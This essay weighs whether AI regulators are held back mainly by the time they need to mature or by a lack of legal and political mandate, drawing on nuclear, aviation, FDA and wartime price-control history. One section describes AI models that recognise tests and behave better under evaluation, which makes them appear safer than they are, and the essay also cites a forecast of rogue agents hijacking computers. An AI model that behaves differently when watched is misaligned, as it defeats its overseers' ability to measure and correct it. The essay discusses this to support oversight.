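# Whether AI regulatory capacity is limited by time or by political mandate

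## What does it mean for regulatory capacity to be limited by time or by mandate?

Regulatory capacity is a government's ability to set rules for an activity, check whether firms follow them and act when firms do not. People who want governments to have this capacity for artificial intelligence disagree about what limits it. Some think a competent regulator needs years to mature, even if its founding law is generous. Others think governments can build one quickly once clear law, money and clear political support are in place, and that AI regulation lacks these.

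The argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If regulators mature slowly, a government should start building one now with whatever powers it already has, and may want AI development to slow down in the meantime. If they mature fast, most of the delay comes before a law passes, so persuading legislators is the main way to get a working regulator sooner.

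### The parts of regulatory capacity

Xavier (2026) calls a country's readiness for AI a "composite capacity problem" in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, a synthesis of earlier work with no new data. For a regulator of frontier AI, this capacity has at least seven parts. A legislature can create some of them by voting, but it can only fund the others and wait for them to develop.

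| Part | What a legislature can grant in a day | What has to accumulate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal authority | Powers to demand information, inspect, fine or block a release | Rulings and detailed rules that settle how far the powers reach |
| Money | A budget | Very little, provided the budget survives each year |
| Skilled staff | Posts, and permission to pay well for them | People who take the posts and learn the work |
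| Access to models and information | A duty on companies to open their models and records | Secure facilities, and staff who know what to ask for |
| Methods of testing | Research funds | Tests that reliably measure what a model can do |
| Procedures | Deadlines and rights of appeal | Routines, guidance and precedents |
| Reputation for competence and independence | Formal protection from ministers and industry | A record of sound decisions |

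Authority is the easiest part of regulatory capacity to grant. A single bill could include every power that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes for a national regime: advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments before they start, audits and inspections of data centres, and a regulator's approval before release. The regulator would then need people who can read a risk assessment and judge whether it is any good.

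Staff shortages are harder to classify as a limit of time or of mandate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which makes the case for private bodies over state ones, cites fixed government pay scales and slow hiring as obstacles to recruiting experts. Governments set these pay scales and hiring rules and can waive them, so some of what looks like a shortage of time is a shortage of mandate. Even with a waiver, regulators would still be limited by the supply of suitable people and the time they need to learn an unfamiliar job.

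Legislation can do less to supply testing methods than any other part of regulatory capacity. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) expects much of the most advanced evaluation work to stay inside the companies, yet argues that governments need an evaluation practice of their own before they can audit anyone. Some of the necessary science does not exist anywhere, so nobody knows how to write some of the standards that regulators would check companies against. *We're Not Ready*, an essay about safeguards at AI companies rather than about regulators, estimates that information security will take years of work and declines to predict when breakthroughs will come in alignment, the science of making AI systems act as their designers intend.

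Reputation is the last part of regulatory capacity, and it affects the others. In a regulatory sandbox, firms try out a system under a regulator's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests that firms' willingness to join one depends partly on how expert and well funded they believe it to be. A weak reputation therefore reduces the regulator's access, at least where access is voluntary. Limited expertise also risks what *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) calls regulatory capture, in which officials who know much less than the industry end up serving it, and enforcement suffers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises public comments, some of which warn that guardrails could prove ineffective or even counterproductive at the state's present capacity. If they are right, giving powers to a regulator that is not ready can be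 worse than waiting.

International comparisons give limited help with the right-hand column of the table. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions by what their official documents provide and does not estimate success in enforcement. A country can therefore score well as soon as it publishes its law, before it has enforced any of it.

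### What counts as a mandate

A mandate here means the legal authority, money and sustained political backing to do a stated job. A body needs all three, and it fails in a different way depending on which one it lacks.

A regulator can have legal authority but lack the money to use it. The EU's AI Act gives national authorities new duties, including regulatory sandboxes. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* notes that sandboxes for financial technology have proved extremely resource-intensive, expects the same for AI, and treats the level of funding as a choice for each member state. If a state names an authority but hires no specialists for it, the authority has a legal duty but no staff able to supervise a complicated system.

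A regulator that has money but no authority depends on companies' goodwill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had £360 million in public funding in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), but it can test only what companies agree to hand over.

Political backing can also end. In September 2024 Belfield described frontier AI regulation as government policy in the United States, with companies expected to report the largest training runs and independent bodies expected to test the resulting models. Much of that policy rested on Executive Order 14110, a presidential instruction to federal agencies. In January 2025 a new administration revoked it and, as Prabhakar and colleagues recount, ordered a plan to remove barriers to AI development. The agencies had legal instructions and staff,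 but their political support did not outlast the election. An executive order is also a weaker kind of authority than a statute, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of losing political support. Political backing without legal authority or staff produces declarations such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which drew governments' attention to frontier risks but did not oblige companies to do anything.

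### The timing condition

Three quantities turn the dispute into something one can calculate:

- W, the waiting time, runs from now until a government gives a regulator a sufficient mandate.
- B, the building time, runs from the mandate until the regulator can do its job.
- D, the date of need, is the time from now until AI systems arrive that the regulator must be able to handle.

Capacity arrives in time if

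W + B ≤ D.

People who hold the time view believe B is large. Suppose a law passes in one year (W), the regulator then needs six years to become competent (B), and the systems that matter arrive four years from now (D). W + B is 7, so the regulator is three years late. Passing the law tomorrow would bring W down to zero, but the regulator would still be two years late.

People who hold the mandate view believe W is large and B is small. Suppose the law takes five years and the regulator takes one, with the same four years until the date of need. The regulator would then be ready after six years, two years late. Even if it worked from its first day (B = 0), it would be a year late. If the law passed in two years instead, the regulator would be ready after three, a year early. The mandate is the binding constraint in this example, meaning the shortage whose removal would raise capacity soonest,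 while removing others would change little.

These figures are invented, but they illustrate a point that is often overlooked. A year saved from W is worth exactly as much as a year saved from B, so we need to know how much governments could shorten each, not just which is longer. A six-year building time that emergency hiring could cut to two years is a much weaker argument for the time view than a four-year building time that nothing can cut. A pause, a temporary halt to the development of more capable frontier AI, would change the other side of the condition by making D larger.

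Published estimates rarely cover every term in the sum. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, contrasted the several years Congress can take to act with the one or two years of further progress that he thinks would probably produce AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If W is three years and D is two, the condition fails even if B is zero. By September Amodei (2026) had given a shorter estimate for one danger in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that within 6–12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Both values of D are forecasts by Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies such a regulator would oversee. He gives no estimate of B when comparing Congress's pace with AI progress, but he suggests that private organisations, authorised and inspected by the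 government, could do the testing. This might shorten B by using experts who already have jobs elsewhere.

*The bottleneck is political will, not research*, an August 2026 essay, supports the mandate view by claiming that good AI safety practices already exist and governments do not enforce them. Its author runs an advocacy think tank and tells readers to discount the essay accordingly. A larger problem is that the essay compares political will with research, so it offers little evidence about how long an agency would take to build. *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, provides better evidence that W is long. It followed 1,419 AI bills in US states from 2017 to 2026 and found that most never reached a floor vote, but this finding doesn't establish B either.

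The time view has a similar gap. Belfield writes that institutions to govern frontier AI "may take years or decades" to build, and recalls that the international regime for nuclear energy took decades. He means treaties and international agencies as well as national regulators, and the nuclear decades include the years when states were still deciding whether to agree, so they include both W and B. He also describes the path as incremental and says the first steps have already been taken.

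Simple addition also oversimplifies the process. Work done before the mandate can shorten B afterwards. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which announced AISI under its first name, described building technical expertise inside the state first and then using it to inform the regulatory framework. Mandates may also come in stages, which gives each duty its own value of W. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. A later regulation revised the schedule for several of the duties on high-risk systems.

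"Its job" can also mean different things. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that regulators start by holding developers to broad principles, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level, and move to specific rules as they gain capacity. An agency might be ready to collect incident reports within months, but judging a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough, is far more demanding. Two people can disagree about B simply because one is thinking of incident reports and the other of safety cases.

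D is also uncertain, so the condition can only give a probability that D is at least W + B. Suppose someone thinks there is a 75% chance that the critical systems are at least three years away and a 50% chance that they are at least five years away. A regulator ready in three years then has a 75% chance of being in time, and one ready in five years has a 50% chance. Being ready sooner is therefore valuable even to someone who thinks the deadline is probably distant.

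### Testing the two views against cases

Historical cases can help us estimate B if we ask of each one what happened when a body had time but no mandate, and what happened when it had a mandate but little time.

If bodies with no real powers stayed weak for decades, then time alone does not build capacity, though a defender of the time view could still argue that B is large. Agencies that received law, money and backing are more informative. If one was competently enforcing its rules within a year or two, then B can be small, at least for that job. If it floundered for years, then capacity depended on more than political will. In both cases, the time should be measured from the mandate to the first competent enforcement rather than to the opening of an office, which a government can do in a week.

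Such cases are misleading if one picks only the successes. If twenty agencies were founded in emergencies with full mandates, five might work well within two years and the other fifteen never. Someone who read only histories of the five would conclude that a determined government can build a regulator in two years, even though only one in four attempts succeeded. Governments also tend to give their firmest support to tasks that look both urgent and feasible, so part of the speed may come from the task rather than the mandate.

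People who hold the time view can make a similar mistake by looking at admired old agencies and assuming that they took as long to build as they have existed. A regulator that is excellent after fifty years may already have been adequate after five. Researchers can avoid both errors by choosing cases based on what the regulator was given at the start, before looking at how it turned out, and by including little-remembered ones.

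Weapons and vaccine programmes need extra care as comparisons, because their product differs from a regulator's. A test can show whether a bomb explodes, and a trial can show whether a vaccine protects people. A regulator succeeds when harm doesn't happen, which is hard to observe and easy to claim credit for. A government in a hurry can fund several vaccine designs at once and needs only one to work, but it can hardly run several rival regulators and keep the best. Contractors on a crash programme want to deliver because the state is their customer, whereas a regulated company may have reasons to withhold what it knows. Amodei himself concedes that regulators often lack the information to make the right decisions. A regulator must also keep making legally defensible decisions for years, about products that keep changing.

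These programmes show how fast a state can spend and recruit when it wants to, which is relevant to the money and staff in the table. They are much weaker evidence of how fast it can develop procedures or a reputation. A wartime office that set prices and prosecuted sellers who violated them is a closer comparison for an AI regulator than the laboratory that built the atomic bomb.

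## Why might a regulator need years to mature?

If B, the building time, is as long as proponents of the time view believe, some of the delay comes from the time people and institutions need to learn, which extra money does little to shorten. The rest comes from pay, budgets and rules that a legislature could change.

### Training an inspector

The US nuclear and aviation regulators both publish figures on training. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) requires staff assigned to inspect reactors to qualify within 24 months. They first complete a basic level, which the NRC expects to take several months, and may then carry out limited inspections under close supervision. Next they learn a speciality such as fire protection or cybersecurity. Most finish by facing a board of at least three colleagues, who question them for about two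 hours, mainly on what they would do in realistic situations. An inspector who later moves permanently to another speciality has two more years to qualify for it.

Some specialities take longer. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) repeats the office's 2021 finding that inspectors who check how sites account for nuclear material could need more than two years to qualify. The office also found that the NRC had worryingly few of these inspectors and no plan for quickly training more.

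Initial training is much shorter in aviation, but it builds on experience that recruits gained in the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* for 2026 puts initial technical training at one to 15 weeks, depending on the speciality, though this covers only the opening courses. The average recruit to the FAA's safety staff is 46 years old. *Aviation Safety*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that the FAA mostly hires people who already know the industry. Airlines and manufacturers have therefore already done much of the training. The FAA gives no figure for how long a new inspector takes to become fully competent.

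Even if an inspector can qualify in two years, a large inspectorate can take much longer to build. Trainees can learn at the same time, but only as many as there are qualified people to teach them. Suppose a new agency has ten qualified inspectors and each can train one newcomer every two years. It will have 20 inspectors after two years, 40 after four and 80 after six. If it could hire another 30 qualified people at the start, it would reach 80 after two years. These numbers are invented, but they show why the first few experienced recruits matter so much, and why a country with nobody to borrow them from is much worse off.

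Governments can reduce the delay that training causes. The NRC tells supervisors to accept earlier experience in place of training whenever possible, and it allows technical experts who have never qualified to support inspections under the guidance of someone who has. The NRC Office of the Inspector General describes a route by which some technical reviewers can qualify without further training once a manager has checked what they know. An AI regulator could adopt all of these practices, but many of the people with relevant experience work for the companies it would oversee. To recruit them, it would need competitive pay and sensible rules about conflicts of interest, both of which a legislature controls.

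Much of the staff shortage at established agencies also has little to do with how long people take to learn. Behm (2026) told Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* that 33% of inspector posts were vacant at the FAA office that oversees United Airlines. In 2015 the NRC set out to cut its staff by 10% over five years because it expected interest in nuclear technology to decline, and it eliminated many of the posts that coordinated training. By 2023 it was trying to hire 400 people to handle an expected wave of new reactors.

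According to Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2017), GAO found that the NRC set workforce goals only as far ahead as its two-year budget cycle, which risked leaving too little time to develop the skills the agency would need. If training takes two years and the plan covers two years, a recruit hired to meet a newly planned need will qualify at about the time the plan runs out. Training does take time, but a government that planned further ahead could start it earlier.

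Age alone does not give an agency good training. GAO found in 2020 that the FAA's safety office, part of an agency founded in 1958, did not regularly assess whether its inspectors and engineers as a group had the skills it needed. GAO also recommended that the FAA check its training courses against those skills. In December 2025 GAO still listed that recommendation as open and was waiting for the FAA to finish its first round of reviews for inspectors.

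### Why twice the effort does not halve the time

A defender of the time view can accept all of this and still argue that learning is hard to speed up. In 1989, the economists Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool called this problem "time-compression diseconomies". They argued that a rich newcomer cannot quickly match an established company because some assets, such as know-how, build up only through steady investment. Spending at a given rate for two years adds more know-how than spending at twice that rate for one year, although the total is the same.

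A simple formula shows how this works. Let K be the know-how gained, T the number of years and e the effort per year, and suppose that

K = T × √e.

Two years at ordinary effort (e = 1) give K = 2. One year at double effort gives only about 1.4. To reach 2 in a single year, the agency would need four times the ordinary effort, which would raise the total effort from two units to four. The square root is an illustrative assumption. Nobody has measured the curve for regulators, and it surely differs between tasks. Renting offices twice as fast probably takes little extra effort, but teaching someone to judge a company's safety claims twice as fast may take a great deal.

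One reason a regulator might need years to mature is that some lessons depend on earlier ones. Trainees at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission need special permission to take courses out of order, and whoever requests it must explain how the trainee will get the full benefit of a course without first taking its prerequisites. Another reason is that feedback takes time. An official who orders a company to fix a fault learns whether the order worked only after the company has tried to fix it.

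These diseconomies make it expensive, but not impossible, to build a regulator quickly. A legislature that believed it would need the regulator soon could decide to spend four years' money on two years of progress. The argument is therefore strongest against people who expect a regulator to mature quickly on an ordinary budget, and much weaker against those who want emergency funding.

Dierickx and Cool also pointed out that assets of this kind erode without upkeep, and the FAA's staffing figures illustrate this. In the 2025 fiscal year the FAA hired 338 safety inspectors and lost 424, a net loss of 86. It plans to hire 351 in 2026 and expects to lose an average of 292 a year over the coming decade. If both figures hold, it will have to recruit and train 351 people to grow the workforce by 59. Keeping an experienced inspector adds as much to the headcount as hiring a new one, and the experienced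 inspector already knows the job. The FAA offers some recruits $25,000 if they agree to serve for three years, so it evidently thinks money can help it recruit and keep inspectors.

### Judgement that comes from handling cases

Some of what an inspector knows is hard to write down. An experienced inspector may notice that a plant manager's explanation doesn't fit the maintenance records, but be unable to give a general rule for spotting such discrepancies. Inspectors acquire this tacit knowledge mostly by working beside someone who already has it.

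The NRC organises some of its training on this assumption. Its resident inspectors, who work at a particular reactor site, can qualify by a route that requires no formal training apart from a short list of courses (NRC, 2025). They learn mainly through mentoring. Trainees first prepare away from the site, then do basic duties under direct supervision, and then run the daily work themselves while a senior inspector teaches them the harder parts. The final assessment puts them under pressure in a simulated environment.

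Agencies can also lose this knowledge. Behm reported that managers at the FAA office overseeing the airline SkyWest changed without a formal process for handing over cases. The office lost institutional knowledge, communicated less well with the airline, and took longer to resolve breaches of the rules. *Statement of David Spero* (Spero, 2025) describes a similar problem among the technicians who maintain air traffic equipment. They can take up to three years to train, and the FAA tends not to hire replacements until the veterans have retired, so the newcomers have nobody to learn from. Spero leads the technicians' union and has an interest in more hiring, but the overlap he proposes between veterans and their replacements is a small expense compared with the loss of knowledge.

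There is some evidence that a regulator speeds up as it handles more cases. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission scheduled 27 months to review a construction permit for TerraPower, a company developing a new type of reactor, and finished in 18. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), an advocacy group, expects two further reviews to take 17 and 18.5 months. It attributes the faster pace to lessons from experience, along with "disciplined project management and clear communication".

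But political direction also changed over the same period. One observer quoted in Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026) thought the main cause of change at the NRC was the ADVANCE Act, in which Congress told the agency to rewrite its mission statement to include enabling the industry as well as keeping it safe. The published figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations. Faster reviews also aren't necessarily better, and it will take years of operation to find out whether these missed anything.

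A new AI regulator would have trouble finding enough cases to learn from. If five companies each released three important models a year, three review teams would get five cases each, and a reviewer might need several years to see a model that fails in an unusual way. Staff could practise on models already on the market, or on invented cases as the NRC's trainees do. A law could also bring in more cases by requiring companies to report incidents and large training runs as well as releases. These measures would help a good deal, but I doubt they would replace the experience of making a decision that a company then challenges.

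### Notice, comment and the courts

To bind companies with a new rule, even an experienced US agency must normally publish a proposal, invite public comments, consider the objections and then publish a final rule with its reasons. Opponents can ask a court to strike the rule down, and the court may do so if the agency exceeded its powers or ignored a serious objection. Agencies therefore spend much of their time preparing a record that will survive a lawsuit.

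How long this takes varies. In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, a new route for licensing advanced reactors. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance describes it as a multi-year rulemaking, and Roll Call reported that the NRC called it the agency's first new set of regulations since 1989. The FAA rewrote its rules for light-sport aircraft faster. It published its proposal in 2023 and the final rule in July 2025, so the public part took about two years. According to the FAA, staff handled thousands of comments, revised about 100 sections of the regulations, and met every milestone on an "aggressive schedule". Congress called for the rule in a 2024 statute, after the work had begun.

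Two years would be a long time in AI. Legislatures can shorten rulemaking by writing the main requirements into the statute, or by letting an agency issue temporary rules and consult afterwards. But these shortcuts can leave in mistakes that comments often reveal, and companies that have had no chance to object in advance have more reason to do so in court.

What happens before a rule is finished may matter more than how long the rule takes. For example, the law forbids flying a drone beyond the pilot's sight without the FAA's approval, so the agency has regulated these flights for years without a general rule. Operators currently need individual permission in many cases, and the FAA expects its proposed general rules to remove the need for most of these waivers and exemptions. Slow rulemaking in this case mostly holds back the drone industry.

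Companies can mostly release a frontier AI model unless a rule forbids it, so they remain unrestricted while a rule is being written. A legislature could reverse this default by requiring approval before release from the day the law takes effect. The delay would then fall on the companies, giving them a strong interest in a quick and well-staffed regulator. This might still be bad policy, since an inexperienced agency with a veto could block useful products for no good reason. But the legislature determines how much harm slow procedure does when it chooses the default.

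### Reputation

Besides law and trained staff, a regulator relies on its reputation, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter considers central. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), he argues that much of the agency's influence came from its standing with scientists, doctors, politicians and drug companies. Companies that brought one drug after another to the same reviewers learned what those reviewers would accept and began to design their trials accordingly, so the agency shaped research long before it ruled on a particular drug. Carpenter traces how this deference grew over decades.

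The best-known episode in that history involved thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, withheld approval in the early 1960s because she found the evidence of safety inadequate. Her decision earned the FDA a good reputation, which helped it gain stronger powers from Congress in 1962.

I think the case supports the mandate view more than it first appears to. Kelsey had only recently joined the FDA when the application reached her. She could hold it up because a 1938 law had given the agency power to keep a new drug off the market until it had reviewed the evidence that the drug was safe. A defender of the time view can correctly answer that the agency she joined had two decades of practice in using that power. Either way, the FDA was making binding decisions long before it commanded the deference that Carpenter describes.

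Reputation is probably the part of regulatory capacity that money can speed up least. Fees from drug companies later paid for faster reviews, but people trusted those reviews because of a record of sound decisions, which no fee could have bought. A young AI regulator without such a record would face more lawsuits, and companies would be quicker to bypass it and lobby ministers. It could still do its work, including fining companies, but it would be weaker and more dependent on political backing.

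### How much of the nuclear timetable belongs to the regulator?

People who expect a regulator to take years to build sometimes cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose guidance for countries new to nuclear power suggests that a first programme takes about 10 to 15 years. The guidance, called the Milestones approach, has three phases. A country first studies the option until it can make an informed commitment, then prepares until it is ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract for a plant, and finally builds the plant and gets ready to operate it.

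The regulator is only one item on a list that also includes finance, the electricity grid, a site and plans for waste. Most of the first phase happens before the government decides to go ahead, so it belongs to W, the waiting time. Much of the last phase is spent building the reactor, which takes years however good the regulator is.

Suppose a country takes three years to decide, four to prepare and six to build the reactor, 13 in all. If it founds the regulator as soon as it decides, the regulator has four years before it must judge a construction permit and ten before it oversees a running reactor. It can train its operations inspectors during construction, and it can hire experienced foreigners, as the United Arab Emirates did. We can therefore infer very little about B from the figure of 10 to 15 years. The figure would support a building time of about four years for the first serious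 decisions, and even that is a guess based on my invented split.

But the comparison also gives supporters of the mandate view a reason for caution. A regulator in a country new to nuclear power has several years to prepare before there is anything to inspect. Frontier AI models are already in use, so an AI regulator would have to learn its job while doing it.

### Tests that do not exist or stop working

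The delays described so far would affect almost any regulator, but AI adds another. A nuclear inspector has established methods for judging whether a weld is sound. An AI inspector may have to judge whether a model could help to carry out a serious cyberattack, or would deceive its users. For some dangers no reliable test exists yet, so an agency can't train its staff to use one. The lack of tests may also be one reason why the EU's technical standards for AI have come late.

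Existing tests also become less useful as models improve. Suppose a regulator sets a hundred difficult hacking problems and treats a score above 60 as a warning. The test is useful while models score between 20 and 80. Once several models score 99 or 100, the regulator knows they have passed the warning score but can no longer use the test to tell which is more dangerous, or how far any model's ability exceeds the hardest problem.

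A regulator can keep its tests from going out of date by replacing them on a schedule. If a good test takes 12 months to develop and stays useful for eight, a single team working on one test at a time will leave the regulator without a working test for four months in every 12. Two teams with staggered start dates could deliver a new test every six months and close the gap. Adding the second team is largely a matter of money, provided suitable people exist. The teams must also guess what models will be able to do a year ahead, and when they guess badly, a test may be out of date on the day it is finished.

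A harder problem arises when a model can detect that it is being tested. Testers have already found remarks in models' written reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. For example, a model might do something harmful in 10% of certain real situations, but detect 80% of the tests that imitate them and behave perfectly in those tests. Testers would see harm in only 2% of their trials (10% of the remaining 20%). If a later version detected 95% of the tests, they would see harm in 0.5%, and might conclude that the model had become four times safer when its real-world behaviour had not changed. Running more of the same tests would increase their confidence in this figure without correcting it.

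This is the best example I know of a delay that political will can't remove. With enough money, a government can hire more researchers, but it can't set a date by which they will learn to detect this kind of behaviour reliably. If models' ability to recognise tests improves faster than researchers' ability to disguise them, a regulator could be further from a trustworthy method after five years than it was at the start.

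A mandate would still help. It could require companies to share records of how people use their models, which would help researchers disguise tests better. It could also require companies to give researchers access to a model's reasoning or internal workings, where they can look for signs that it recognizes a test. A regulator could rely less on staged tests and more on watching models in ordinary use, much as the NRC keeps inspectors at reactor sites instead of relying on occasional visits. Several useful duties don't require this kind of test. For example, officials can use methods from other industries to check whether a company protects its models from theft or reports its accidents honestly.

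That leaves the decision for which a test matters most, whether a particular model is safe enough to release. If nobody can measure the danger, the legislature has to decide whether the company must prove that the model is safe or the regulator must prove that it is dangerous. The first rule delays the release until the science exists, and the second lets it go ahead in the meantime.

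## How quickly did wartime governments build the power to regulate?

Wartime governments have had to hire staff, write rules and defend them in court much faster than peacetime regulators do. The closest comparison for an AI regulator is the US Office of Price Administration (OPA), which set maximum prices for most of what Americans bought during the Second World War, rationed scarce goods and took violators to court. Congress gave it statutory powers in January 1942. By May it was holding down the prices it controlled, but it needed about another year to develop rules that shoppers could check and local bodies that could help enforce them. Its building time, B, was therefore between three and fifteen months, depending on what counts as a working regulator.

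### Twenty months without a law

OPA's origins predated 1942. In May 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt revived an advisory commission from the First World War and included a division for price stabilisation. According to the National Archives' *Records of the Office of Price Administration*, this division became part of a larger office in April 1941, which was renamed OPA that August. The staff could ask companies to keep prices down but had no real sanctions against those that refused.

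Voluntary measures restrained only a few commodity prices and penalised the businessmen who cooperated, according to *Fighting Inflation*, a chapter of an official history of the war administration. The cost of living rose by almost 1% a month during 1941. The price controllers had time but no adequate mandate for 20 months, and they did not become effective. They did use the time to recruit specialists, learn about particular markets and shape the law they wanted.

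The Roosevelt administration's price-control bill reached Congress on 30 July 1941. The House passed it shortly before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December, and Roosevelt signed it on 30 January 1942. The administration already wanted these powers but still had to wait six months for them, including seven weeks after the country entered the war.

The new Emergency Price Control Act gave OPA several ways to enforce its rules. Violators risked a year in prison and a $5,000 fine. Courts could order them to comply, or suspend their right to sell the product for up to a year. Overcharged customers could sue the seller for three times the overcharge or $50, whichever was higher.

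The law also limited delays from lawsuits. A business that objected to a rule had to protest to OPA, which generally had 30 days to respond, and could then appeal to the Emergency Court of Appeals. The rule stayed in force in the meantime. Protests soon came in faster than OPA could review them. The government's *Memorandum for the United States* in a later case set out a more basic objection, that it was unconstitutional to stop defendants from challenging a price rule at their criminal trials. The Supreme Court rejected this objection in *Yakus v. United States* in 1944.

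Congress gave OPA much less freedom over food prices. OPA could not cap a farm product's price until that price had reached the highest of four benchmarks. One was 110% of "parity", a price meant to give farmers the purchasing power they had between 1909 and 1914. OPA also needed the agriculture secretary's approval, a condition the Senate added by 48 votes to 37 after lobbying by farm organisations.

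### What three months were enough for

On 28 April 1942 OPA issued the General Maximum Price Regulation, which barred sellers from charging more than the highest March price for almost everything that ordinary consumers bought. OPA could write this rule quickly because it based the caps on past sales instead of working out a fair price for each product.

The food exemptions allow a comparison of what OPA achieved with and without legal authority. According to the Office of Price Administration's *Third Quarterly Report for the Period Ended October 31, 1942* (1943), retail prices of the foods under the ceiling rose by 0.4% after May, while those of exempt foods rose by 15.9%. Congress loosened the restrictions on 2 October. Three days later OPA set ceilings for poultry, butter, cheese, eggs, flour and several other foods, which raised the share of retail food prices under control from 60%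 to 90%. This is the best evidence in OPA's history for the mandate view, because OPA had been unable to act on these prices for months and then did so within days with roughly the same staff.

The comparison still overstates the ceiling's effect. The prices of exempt foods had also risen in the same months of 1941, about half as fast, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. Shoppers who could not find controlled goods may also have bought uncontrolled ones instead, pushing up their prices.

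A rule that is quick to write can be hard to comply with. Some shops had sold canned vegetables in March at prices based on older, cheaper stock, and by early summer their suppliers were charging more than the shops could legally charge customers. One retailer would have had to pay $2 wholesale for a case of asparagus that it could sell for no more than $1.75. Packers and distributors threatened to strike, and OPA eventually adjusted the ceilings so that the 1942 crop could reach the shops.

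By then OPA was struggling. *Fighting Inflation* describes the national office as reasonably well staffed by the summer of 1942, but short of experienced managers. Hundreds of petitions from businesses claiming hardship "swamped" it, and nobody had set general policies for deciding them. Lawyers and price specialists spent months agreeing on rules, which the public then found hard to understand. Many of the 25 district offices had officially opened but were not ready for business. OPA wanted to replace the freeze with more precise rules, but the overload delayed them for months.

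Training also came late. The lectures collected in the Office of Price Administration's *A Manual of Price Control* (1943) began in December 1942, seven months after the general price ceiling took effect. Someone who thinks regulatory capacity is limited by time could fairly say that in the summer of 1942 the agency had strong powers but too little experience.

### Local boards and volunteers

The US Office of Price Administration (OPA) had built a national rationing network before it had its price law. The government froze tyre stocks the day after Pearl Harbor and began rationing tyres on 5 January 1942. With the help of administrators appointed by state governors, OPA set up 8,000 local rationing boards, which were soon rationing cars, sugar and typewriters as well.

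In 1943 the Office of Price Administration (OPA) began using its local boards to check prices. Officials had conceded by April that they needed a clearer system of price control, according to the Oregon Secretary of State's *Holding the Line on Inflation*. In May OPA began setting ceilings for whole communities, so shoppers no longer needed to know what a particular shop had charged in March 1942. By June the agency was rapidly adding price panels to its 5,500 local boards, according to its *OPA Bulletin for Schools and Colleges* (1943).

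Time's *The New OPA* put the agency's 1943 workforce at 48,500 paid employees and 50,000 volunteers. Counts of volunteers vary. Kugel's popular history repeats an estimate of more than 30,000, who helped control 90% of the goods in over 600,000 shops. Later in the war, the agency's head reported that four out of five people working with it were unpaid.

Only a small part of this workforce investigated violations. An article published by FEE, a free-market foundation, reports 2,000 to 5,000 investigators at different times, working under 500 to 1,000 attorneys. Each investigator would have had to cover 120 to 300 of the 600,000 shops, as well as manufacturers and wholesalers. OPA could not have inspected them all regularly, so it depended on volunteers, complaints and the willingness of most sellers to comply.

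### Measured inflation and hidden evasion

The official price record is impressive. The cost of living rose by 12.6% in the year before the general ceiling. According to the Office of Price Administration (OPA, 1946), consumer prices rose by slightly over 3% from May 1943 until Japan surrendered in August 1945. Over the whole war they rose by 31%, compared with 62% between the last month of peace in 1914 and the armistice of 1918. OPA chose these comparisons and had an interest in the result. Some prices also rose faster than the average, with clothing up about 17% between the spring of 1943 and February 1946.

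Some of the inflation was hidden. According to Econlib, sellers added fat to hamburger and made chocolate bars smaller, and landlords spent less on maintaining rent-controlled flats. Cato Institute's *Let's Not Romanticize World War II Price Controls* also points to the hours people spent looking for scarce goods, which price indexes leave out.

Others broke the law. In 1944 OPA estimated that as much as 17% of the meat trade went through the black market, according to the National Park Service (2023). The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, cites an estimate that one business in fifteen faced charges and one in five received a warning. In 1945 OPA completed 193,348 investigations and recorded 167,220 violations. These counts do not measure how common cheating was, because investigators presumably looked where they expected to find it.

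More staff produced more enforcement. In late 1945 OPA needed people elsewhere and cut the number of investigators working on meat before it reached the shops from over 900 to about 370. The weekly peak in penalties and lawsuits they started fell from about 400 to about 150. Mills and Rockoff (1987), in *Compliance with Price Controls in the United States and the United Kingdom*, concluded that British controls produced less evasion than American ones. They attributed this mainly to tighter regimentation: Britain controlled every stage of production, limited the range of products and put relatively more resources into managing and enforcing the rules. Much of OPA's failure therefore seems to have come from a shortage of money and authority, which more years of practice would not have supplied.

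Even OPA's critics generally accept that it had a real effect on prices. The FEE article quotes the economic historian Hugh Rockoff's conclusion that a modern state can control prices even when demand far outgrows output. By 1943 OPA was a working regulator, though people evaded some of its controls.

### Munitions and research

The production agencies changed more often than the price controllers. Roosevelt's administration appointed a War Resources Board in August 1939 and let it lapse within months. The advisory commission followed in May 1940, then the Office of Production Management in January 1941, the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board in August 1941 and finally the War Production Board (WPB) in January 1942. The WPB could reserve scarce materials for war work and stop companies from making inessential goods. The Office for Emergency Management's *Victory* reported that the WPB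 set up 13 regional offices that spring and denied further help for at least 60 days to a builder that had broken its priority rules.

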